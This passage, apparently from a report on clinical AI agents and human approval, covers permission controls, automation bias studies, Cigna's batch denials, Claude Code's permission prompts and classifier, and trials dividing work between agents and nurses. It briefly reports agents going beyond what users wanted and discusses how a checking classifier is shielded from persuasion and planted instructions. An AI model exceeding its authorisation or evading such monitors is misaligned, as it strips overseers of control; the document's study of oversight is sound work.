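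Marking each approval as used prevents one signature from releasing the same order twice. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested this with a small prototype for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same approval arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. They don't claim the prototype is ready for real use, and they list what such a check can't establish, including whether the evidence behind the decision is true and whether every route to the outside world passes through the check. If the clinic still accepted renewals by fax, for example, those renewals would bypass `issue`.

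### Decision2Care

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, presented in November 2026, takes the closed list further with Decision2Care, a system that works up emergency patients without writing any text. A decision model answers each question by giving a probability to every option on a menu, and a separate controller uses fixed rules to turn the answers into actions.

Each round, the menu contains the tools still available, such as a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, plus the option of making a final diagnosis. The model gives the options probabilities that add up to 1, and the controller carries out the most probable one. Yes/no questions settle the details within a tool. For example, the controller orders a particular blood test if the probability that it should is at least 0.5. It adds the result to the patient's state and starts another round, up to a limit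 of 30 tool actions. The model can't request a test that doesn't exist, because it only scores options that someone has put on the menu.

At each step the system logs the question, what it knew about the patient, the probability of every option and the rule the controller applied. One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed her gallbladder. On her history alone, the model still gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder and only 0.05 to a blood clot in the lung, which was the right diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see when the assessment changed, and can remove a result and rerun the work-up to find out whether the diagnosis depended on it.

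The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to one US hospital, covering 12 diseases, and ran each case five times. It made the correct diagnosis in 86.5% of runs. An agent that reasons in text scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on which of three language models it used. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while the text agent took more than 90 seconds. On these figures, the menus reduced accuracy little or not at all compared with the text agent using the weakest model, and by about five points compared with it using the strongest. The comparison isn't quite even, because Decision2Care received each patient's recorded history directly, while the text agent had to get it from a simulated patient.

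The researchers also tested whether the system could tell which cases to hand to a clinician. In one run, they set a confidence threshold that let it keep about half the cases, and it got 265 of those 269 right (98.5%). The 277 it handed over included 67 of its 71 errors, so it was already right on about three-quarters of the cases a clinician would have had to review. In each of the four errors it kept, its confidence had risen sharply after a single imaging report. In one of them, the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis, but the system adopted the phrase "compatible with acute cholecystitis" from an ultrasound report as its diagnosis.

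The evaluation was retrospective, so no patient received care based on the system's choices. When the system ordered a test, it could see the result only if the hospital had done that test at the time. A report existed for 72% of the CT scans it requested but only 15% of the MRI scans. The researchers say its confidence thresholds would need validation at any hospital that wanted to use it. They also say only prospective studies can show how clinicians would use the log, how much reviewing it would cost and whether patients would benefit.

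### Widening a role on purpose

An agent's role should sometimes grow. Suppose Amadi spends an hour a day booking potassium tests for patients whose last result is too old, and the clinic is considering whether the agent could book them.

Someone first writes a proposal, specifying the new action (booking a potassium test), the patients it covers (those on lisinopril whose last result is more than a year old) and what stays forbidden (any other test, and any message to the patient beyond the standard appointment notice). A proposal to "let the agent handle bloods" would be too vague to turn into a permission.

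The clinic then needs evidence about the new step, because the agent's two good years of summarising letters don't show much about how it would book tests. For two months, the agent could suggest tests while Amadi kept booking them, and she could record every suggestion she would have refused and every patient the agent missed.

A named person approves the change, preferably not the manager whose backlog it would clear. The controlled-substance rule is stricter and requires two people for any change to who may sign prescriptions.

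A trial period follows, perhaps three months with at most ten bookings a day. The permission should expire automatically at the end, so that the agent goes back to suggesting tests unless someone renews it. During the trial, Amadi should be able to switch the permission off in a minute and see a list of the bookings already made. She should try this once before she needs it.

Official and clinical advice is to expand an agent's role gradually, but it does not specify the steps. ASD (2026) recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. Dinc and Ardic would widen an agent's boundaries gradually, through formal validation, as it proves reliable in a narrow role. *PegasusAI Studio* has three levels of autonomy: the agent only proposes changes, acts but needs approval for riskier steps, or acts without confirmation. Its developers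 have not yet moved any class of action to the third level.

Permissions can also grow without any of this. A technician might add the right to book tests because the agent keeps producing an error message, or a supplier's update might arrive with a new tool already switched on. The agent could end up with the same permission it would have after the trial, but nobody would have checked whether it books the right tests, and nobody would be watching for mistakes or know whom to ask to remove the permission.

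Software can make it harder to add to an agent's permissions unnoticed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts and updates the rules for an agent's tools. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the rules, and a logic solver ensures that any update expanding the agent's privileges needs approval. A clinic without such a system could compare the agent's permissions with the signed role table every night and alert the medical lead to any difference.

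### What software can't enforce

*Never the Number* (2026) sets out a strict principle for systems that act. A component that can make things up may influence which action someone proposes, but it may "never influence which action is executed". The approval-bound rule follows this as far as software can, but in the clinic the executed action is usually the one the agent proposed. If the agent leaves a cough out of its summary and Dr Koch signs the renewal, `issue` sends exactly what she approved and every check works as designed, yet the agent has still influenced the treatment. It can also do so through framing, for example by calling a worrying symptom "mild". A separate problem is whether Dr Koch really decides when she signs, and a fingerprint can't ensure that she does.

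Narrow roles also make agents less useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should judge these controls by wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. If the clinic sorts actions into a few broad categories, the software will block harmless actions, but if it uses many narrow categories, someone has to maintain them. Restricting data can even do harm. If a clinic withheld psychiatric letters from the agent for privacy, the agent would miss a letter about starting lithium, which lisinopril can raise to a toxic level. There is also no reliable method for writing the right policy, a problem that *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* treats as unsolved.

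Escalation rules miss cases as well. Dinc and Ardic warn that badly set thresholds can let critical changes through, while too many alerts wear people out. Decision2Care shows how a threshold can fail when the evidence is misleading. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, the system rightly became much less confident and kept only 4.2% of cases instead of escalating them. But it was wrong in about one in six of the cases it kept.

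This leaves three steps in the clinic's role table that depend on trust in the agent's behaviour: picking out symptoms in the message (step 2), searching the letters and notes (step 4) and summarising the case for Dr Koch (step 5). Permissions can stop the agent from replying to the patient, altering the notes or signing the order, but they can't ensure that it noticed the word "tickle", found the letter about a changed dose or gave either enough prominence.

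## Does human approval keep the decision with the human?

With the approval-bound order, the clinic's software can prove that Dr Koch signed a prescription and that the pharmacy received exactly what she signed, but not that she thought about it. The fingerprint and the log entry would look the same if she had signed while talking on the phone, so a recorded approval is only weak evidence that the person who gave it used their judgment.

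### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. It can affect how Dr Koch reviews even the first draft of the morning, because a completed renewal from a system that is usually right looks correct. Approval fatigue develops more slowly, as requests pile up, nearly all of them turn out to be fine, and a person pays less attention to each new one. Either problem can occur without the other, so a developer who distrusts her agent may still approve its fortieth request without checking it.

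*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of complacency and automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. The review traced both to the way people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot to think about. Training probably can't remove the habit entirely, since it is reasonable for a busy person to look away from a machine that is nearly always right.

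*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

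The effect isn't always so large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, wrong advice led participants to reverse a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so this rate isn't comparable with the mammogram figures. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger.

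### Doctors who received wrong advice

Unlike the two earlier experiments, a randomised trial in Pakistan used a language model's written advice, and it is the most direct test of what happens when that advice is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and the results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

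In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers gave half of the physicians the unaltered recommendations and gave the other half a version with errors planted in three of the six. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

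Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three went equally well in both groups, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An error in half the cases is far more than a working doctor should see, and doctors might be warier when errors are that common, or more likely to miss them when they are rare.

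People who read an AI's answer carefully can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

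When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the support themselves, so a persuasive answer may have influenced both the rating and the change of mind. Still, when these physicians looked at the evidence, as a reviewer should, they were looking at evidence CORA had picked.

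Outside experiments, people often ignore what a model offers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies a model drafted for them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a live trial, found no sign that physicians were copying the model's content into their notes. But people who ignore a model can still judge badly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinicians fully followed the model's advice in 19.5% of 1,000 reviewed alerts, and an expert panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

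### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, so it is a good place to look for approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

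An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approved every prompt without reading it. The contrast with plans is some evidence of carelessness, but a developer might reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach. Users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some time bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

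To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

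Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is the clearest sign of fatigue in the data, but people who click quickly see more prompts, so some of it could be due to their making up a larger share of the testers who reached 50.

Anthropic describes the testers as "paid professional testers" but calls them "paid developers" in the caption of a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened none of their own code, which probably made them less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. A doctor who signs for a patient she has met has better reasons to check, so the 13.6% shouldn't be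 read as an estimate for clinics.

Anthropic published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default for most plans on 14 August. It also commissioned the study and sells the product that came out ahead. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

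### Cigna's batch denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims without opening the patients' files. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match what the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor, quoted in NextDraft's *Cigna Na Na Na Na*, said, "We literally click and submit," and put the time at 10 seconds for 50 claims.

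Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 in a month. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 21 days, he could have spent about ten seconds on each request.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, because the software can automatically approve a claim if the diagnosis code is correct. That could well be true of the approvals, but it doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added to the denials. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that his colleagues had feared it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but the legal department had said it was OK.

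In practice, software made these decisions by applying a rule. Cigna could have defended the rule openly, as a written policy with a named person responsible for it. Instead, each denial carried a doctor's name, so a patient who appealed would have assumed the doctor had considered her case.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let the case proceed in part on 30 March 2025. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, but gave permission to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The two sides were still gathering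 evidence in August 2026. By then, according to *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a Connecticut class action that also concerns PxDx.

### Can requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that public policy can create the same false appearance of review on a much larger scale. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He cites evidence that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. If so, Green argues, the requirement gives the public a false sense of security. It also legitimises flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any complaint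 about the software by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green therefore wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve both.

Human review does catch errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In Michigan, the fraud findings that involved an investigator held up better than those the computer made alone. Green could accept both examples, since he objects to relying on untested oversight. The speech-recognition result may also depend on the reviewer being able to compare the note with what was said, a kind of check the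 Cigna doctors lacked.

Another reply is that an approver does more than catch errors. A patient can ask Dr Koch why she refused a renewal and tell her something no rule covers. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person knows the case and can change the result. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed could listen to an applicant but couldn't change a refusal.

Green's remedy can also fail. Cigna's legal department was an institutional check, and it allowed PxDx, according to the former official. A public board might examine an agency's evidence more openly than a company's lawyers would, but after many reviews it could also start approving algorithms with little scrutiny, as tired developers do with commands.

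Green seems right to put the burden of proof on institutions that rely on human approval. A hospital that names clinician approval as its safeguard should be able to say what share of errors the approval catches, and few could. But his evidence gives a hospital little reason to remove the approver while it measures this, unless it was willing to use the agent only because a clinician would be there to approve its decisions.

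### What Dr Koch would need

Dr Koch's signature counts as a decision only if she has information that the agent didn't select. When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who had been right were more likely to change their minds if the citations it had chosen seemed to support that answer. Her screen should show the patient's own message and let her open the original notes without going through the agent's summary. In some cases she should ring the patient, who knows things that nobody has written down.

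The reviewer needs enough time for each case, which at Cigna would have meant minutes rather than seconds. To be independent, she should also form her own view of the case rather than start from the draft, and her pay and workload shouldn't depend on the manager who wants the backlog cleared.

A reviewer has to be able to refuse a draft as easily as she can approve it, and nobody should count a refusal against her. If the software requires an explanation only for refusals, her approval rate will reflect that requirement as much as the quality of the drafts.

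Finally, the person approving must have few enough cases to consider each one. This is the easiest condition to overlook because nobody breaks it on purpose. Each new agent adds a few more drafts to sign, and whoever installs it sees only those drafts, not the total.

Approval can become a formality if any one of these is missing. Dr Koch can't check a case properly if she has an hour but sees only the summary, or if she has the full record but only 30 seconds to read it.

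### One doctor's approvals for a day

Suppose Dr Koch sees 20 patients a day and the clinic uses agents for notes, replies and renewals. *For the record* reports a mean of 4.5 minutes for a clinician to edit a drafted note in simulation. The other times in this table are illustrative.

| Item to approve | Number a day | Minutes for a careful review | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |
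| Replies to patients | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Renewals | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Escalated cases | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| All items | 95 | | 240 |

A careful review of everything takes four hours. If she has 90 minutes, she can give each item 37.5% of the time it needs. A renewal gets 34 seconds, just about enough to read the draft but not to open the notes behind it. In practice she would probably read the escalated cases properly and give the renewals even less time.

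The clinic could first send Dr Koch less to review. The New York health system drafted replies to all messages, including the 80% that received no response, which added to the burden of review. If the agent drafted only the 10 replies a day that Dr Koch asked for, she would save 40 minutes. A signed protocol that let software renew 30 of the simplest prescriptions would save another 45, leaving 155 minutes of work.

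Dr Koch might write some of the replies faster herself. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). If she doesn't write some herself, the clinic would have to find her another hour or give her fewer patients. If it does neither, she will save the hour by reading less, and the approval log won't show it.

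### Designs for approval

People would get fewer requests if they approved a plan instead of each step. Dr Koch could approve "test his potassium, and renew for 90 days at the same dose if it is below 5.0" once, rather than answer three separate prompts. A plan also gives her something to disagree with, which may be part of why Claude Code's users reject so many plans. But a plan leaves out details, which the agent fills in later. Unless the plan were specific enough for software to block anything outside it, approving it would amount to approving whatever the agent did next.

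Dr Koch could also judge a case before seeing the advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also judged first, and when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a right one 15 times out of 23. Judging first therefore doesn't prevent deference, but it leaves a record of it. If Dr Koch wrote "lower the dose" and then signed a renewal at the old one, someone could ask her why. Judging first takes away most of the time an agent saves, so a clinic might do it for one case in ten, chosen at random.

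How a model presents its advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses didn't clearly help, although doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when wrong answers came with step-by-step reasoning. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so these percentages could depend heavily on those particular cases.

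The most direct way to measure attention is to plant errors. The clinic would occasionally put a flawed draft into Dr Koch's queue, and software would stop it from reaching a pharmacy. Some of these drafts should have a wrong dose and others should omit something, such as the cough in March, because a doctor could become good at spotting wrong doses and still miss omissions. She should know that the clinic does this, but not when.

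At one planted error a week, reaching 20 would take almost five months, and each one would take up time she is already short of. Even then, if she caught 15 of the 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A clinic with several doctors could pool their results to find out sooner whether its review works, though it wouldn't learn much about any one doctor.

The clinic can also audit approvals after the fact. The simplest way is to check how long each one took, which is how reporters could show that Cigna's doctors weren't reading claims. Timing exposes only the worst reviews, because a doctor can leave a case open without reading it. In a better audit, a second clinician decides a random sample of approved cases from the original record, without seeing the draft or the first doctor's decision. If the two often disagree, the first review may be weak, or the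 cases may be ones on which good doctors differ. They would have to discuss the cases to find out which.

### Should a second model do the checking?

The testers caught 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. That is some reason to give the whole job to a second model, but the testers weren't reviewing under good conditions, and a doctor with time and the full record might add more.

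A model doesn't get tired, and its designers can control what influences it. The March version of Anthropic's classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent had read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the file contents to keep planted instructions from reaching it. A checking model in Dr Koch's clinic could likewise read the patient's message and the draft order without the agent's summary. But it would also need to read the notes to discover that the agent had left something out, and any misleading text in the notes could then influence it too.

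Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In a clinic, a checker that made the same mistake might take Dr Koch's approval of a dose last year as consent to the same dose now.

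A second model can also advise the person instead of replacing her. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. A wrong green light might also make a doctor more likely to accept bad advice, because it would seem to confirm that advice.

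A second model that can only hold a case and send it to Dr Koch has some authority to stop things, but she still makes every decision to treat. If the model's approval releases an order without her, she has decided only that the model may decide. Letting the model decide may be acceptable for a command on a developer's laptop, since many of the approval prompts there never concerned a consequential decision and the developer can often undo the result.

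It is harder to defend for a prescription. Dr Koch can read a signed protocol before any software applies it, but she can't read a model's judgement in advance. If the clinic wants some renewals to go out without a doctor reviewing each one, fixed software should apply the protocol. The second model could then send doubtful cases to Dr Koch instead, but it shouldn't be able to add cases that the protocol excludes to those that go out without a doctor's review.

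## What have clinical studies of divided roles found?

Few studies have measured what happens when an agent and a clinician work on the same real patients. El Arab and colleagues searched for journal reports up to September 2026 on agents and similar AI systems in nursing and closely related work. They included 28 reports, 23 of them published that year. The systems in 13 reports passed all three tests for agentic behaviour, those in 11 failed at least one, and the other four reports gave too little detail to tell.

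Four of the 13 were about robots, which their developers tested without nurses or patients. Three tested clinical agents on old records or prepared cases, two were about teaching tools, and two were about chatbots that give patients information. Nurses and an agent looked after real patients together in only two of the 13.

None of the 28 reports evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. None compared ways of assigning responsibility, or studied how a hospital investigated a mistake, told the patient and put things right. El Arab and colleagues point out that hospitals may have had such arrangements without reporting them, but the reports don't show which arrangements work better.

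In one of the tests on old records, an emergency-department agent triaged patients, among other tasks. Several conventional prediction models separated urgent from less urgent patients better than the agent did. These models learn from data instead of following written rules, so they aren't quite software in the sense used here. But the result is a reason to try something simpler than an agent first when the data are already in fixed fields.

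Two more of the 28 reports involved real patients, although their systems didn't pass all three tests, presumably because every case went to a specialist in the same way. That makes four studies in which a clinic actually divided the work:

| Setting | What the AI did | What people did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient reception (SSPEC) | Answered patients' questions aloud | Nurses reviewed or changed answers that software had flagged | Satisfaction, repeated questions, negative emotion, ratings of accuracy and safety |
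| Calls before a procedure | Gave approved instructions, recorded replies, passed on concerns | Nurses reviewed and signed off every call and dealt with concerns | Reliability, estimated nursing time |
| Interviews before a specialist visit (PreA) | Took a history and suggested diagnoses and tests in a report | Specialists read the report, saw the patient and made every decision | Length of the consultation, ease of communication, usefulness of the report |
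| Dizziness clinics | Chose the questions and named a diagnosis | Nurses read out the questions and typed the answers, and doctors diagnosed separately | Agreement with the doctor's diagnosis |

Nurses or doctors kept the final say over clinical decisions in all four studies. The studies therefore can't show what happens when an agent makes such decisions alone, but they show some drawbacks of each division of work.

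### Calling a nurse when an answer looks doubtful

In the SSPEC trial, which Wan and colleagues published in 2024, most patients in one group talked to a chatbot at the reception desk, and a nurse stepped in when software detected an uncertain answer. In the other group, nurses answered all the questions. According to El Arab and colleagues, the trial randomly assigned 2,185 people and analysed 2,164 of them, 1,080 in the chatbot group and 1,084 in the nurse group.

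*From general to specific* describes an alert system that runs three checks on each of the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot doesn't have to recognise its own uncertainty. One check compares the answer with phrases that accompanied uncertain answers in the past. Another uses a separate language model, GPT-4.0, to assess whether the answer could be risky. The last measures how well the answer matches the hospital's own information. If an answer fails, the system alerts a nurse, who reviews it.

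Reviewers later identified 40 answers that were uncertain or potentially harmful. The system had flagged 34 of them and missed six, a sensitivity of 85%. With only 40 such answers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 94%. The specificity was 99.8%, so the system would wrongly flag about two of every 1,000 acceptable answers.

Suppose a reception desk gives 10,000 answers a month and 100 of them are risky. At these rates, the nurse would get about 105 alerts, 85 real and 20 false. She would have good reason to take each one seriously, whereas nearly all the prompts that Claude Code's users see are harmless. But the other 15 risky answers would go straight to patients without her seeing them, however well she handled the alerts she did get.

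A clinic could lower the threshold to catch more errors, but this would also produce more alerts. Decision2Care caught 67 of its 71 errors, a higher rate than SSPEC's, but it handed over about half of all cases to do so. Sensitivity also gives every missed error the same weight. Sending a patient to the wrong floor and telling him that his chest pain can wait would each count as one miss, so a clinic choosing a threshold needs to know which kinds of errors it is missing.

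Patients were more satisfied with the combination of chatbot and nurse than with nurses alone, giving mean scores of 3.91 and 3.39. They had to repeat a question in 3.2% of cases with the combination, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone, and negative emotion occurred in 2.4% of cases, compared with 7.8%. Raters found no significant difference between the two in overall accuracy or safety.

These results are probably less certain than the number of patients suggests. Only 20 nurses took part, rotating between the two groups every four hours, and the analysis doesn't seem to have allowed for differences between nurses or shifts. A single nurse or a busy shift could have affected dozens of scores. The trial also didn't measure nurses' total workload. Nor did it record what happened to patients afterwards, so it can't show whether the six missed answers hurt anyone.

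### Having a nurse sign off every call

Kini and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missed alerts by having a registered nurse review and attest to every encounter. In their study, which El Arab and colleagues also summarise, an agent made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients who were about to have a procedure. The rules barred the agent from giving medication advice, so the patient who asked about ibuprofen and her blood thinner would have had to wait for a nurse.

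In the second phase of the study, 24 of 800 calls (3.0%) had a reliability problem. A nurse still had to read every transcript and ring back some of the patients. Even so, Kini and colleagues estimated that preparing a patient with the agent's help took a nurse 8.9 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses said it used to take.

But both figures are shaky. Nurses reported the 20 minutes themselves, and there was no comparison group of patients receiving ordinary calls at the same time. The 8.9 minutes comes from the gaps between one signed report and the next. Kini and colleagues left out gaps of 40 minutes or more, presumably because they assumed the nurse was doing something else. But this would also have excluded a nurse's 45 minutes sorting out one worried patient's medicines, and the agent helped least in cases like that.

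The estimate of nearly nine minutes a patient, compared with Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim, suggests that the nurses were reading what they signed. It doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes they caught.

Nurses reviewed only flagged answers in SSPEC, but they reviewed every transcript of the pre-procedure calls. Checking only flagged answers saves time, but some errors will be missed. A clinic that reviews everything no longer depends on the detector, but it has to find the hours and keep its nurses attentive through hundreds of uneventful transcripts. Banning medication advice from the calls made full review more manageable, because the nurse was mostly checking a fixed script and a patient's replies.

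### Taking the history before the doctor does

In PreA and the dizziness clinics, the AI gathered information and a doctor then saw the patient. The doctor could ask the patient questions directly, which Dr Koch often can't do when she signs a renewal.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of the chatbot PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without a referral. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or not use it. PreA interviewed each patient and wrote the specialist a referral report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

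Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and about four seconds reading each report for the comparison group. Counting reading time, PreA saved the specialist about 65 seconds per patient, or roughly half an hour over a shift of 28 patients.

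PreA didn't save patients any time. Talking to it took 3.51 minutes, so patients who used it spent about 6.7 minutes in total describing their problem, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who didn't. They still found communication easier (3.99 on a five-point scale, against 3.44), and may have been glad of the chance to explain themselves in a hospital that allows four minutes for a visit.

Specialists rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care than the comparison reports, at 3.69 against 1.73. The comparison reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so adding almost any description of the symptoms would have made them more useful.

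PreA could have influenced the specialists, since it suggested a diagnosis before they met the patient. A classifier did little better than chance at telling apart the notes of patients who had and hadn't used PreA, which suggests that the specialists didn't copy its content (see the last section). But the test was for a general change in the notes, and it could easily have missed a dozen patients whose specialist accepted a wrong suggestion.

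A separate comparison found that PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of 576 cases. The two disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases across the history, the diagnosis and the choice of tests. In most of the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare, so if one of those patients had later complained, the hospital would have had a full record of PreA's suggestions but no record of the specialist's thinking.

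Results were similar whether or not staff helped patients use PreA, and the researchers took this as confirmation that PreA could operate on its own. El Arab and colleagues object that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, because the researchers hadn't defined in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent. The trial also didn't measure diagnostic safety, so even equivalent consultation times wouldn't show that staff were unnecessary.

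*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dizziness study in five Chinese clinics that reversed the usual roles. The AI decided what to ask, and a nurse read its questions aloud and typed the patient's replies. The nurses followed a written procedure that prohibited interpreting, summarising or suggesting answers. A doctor who couldn't see the AI's conclusion then examined the patient and made the diagnosis.

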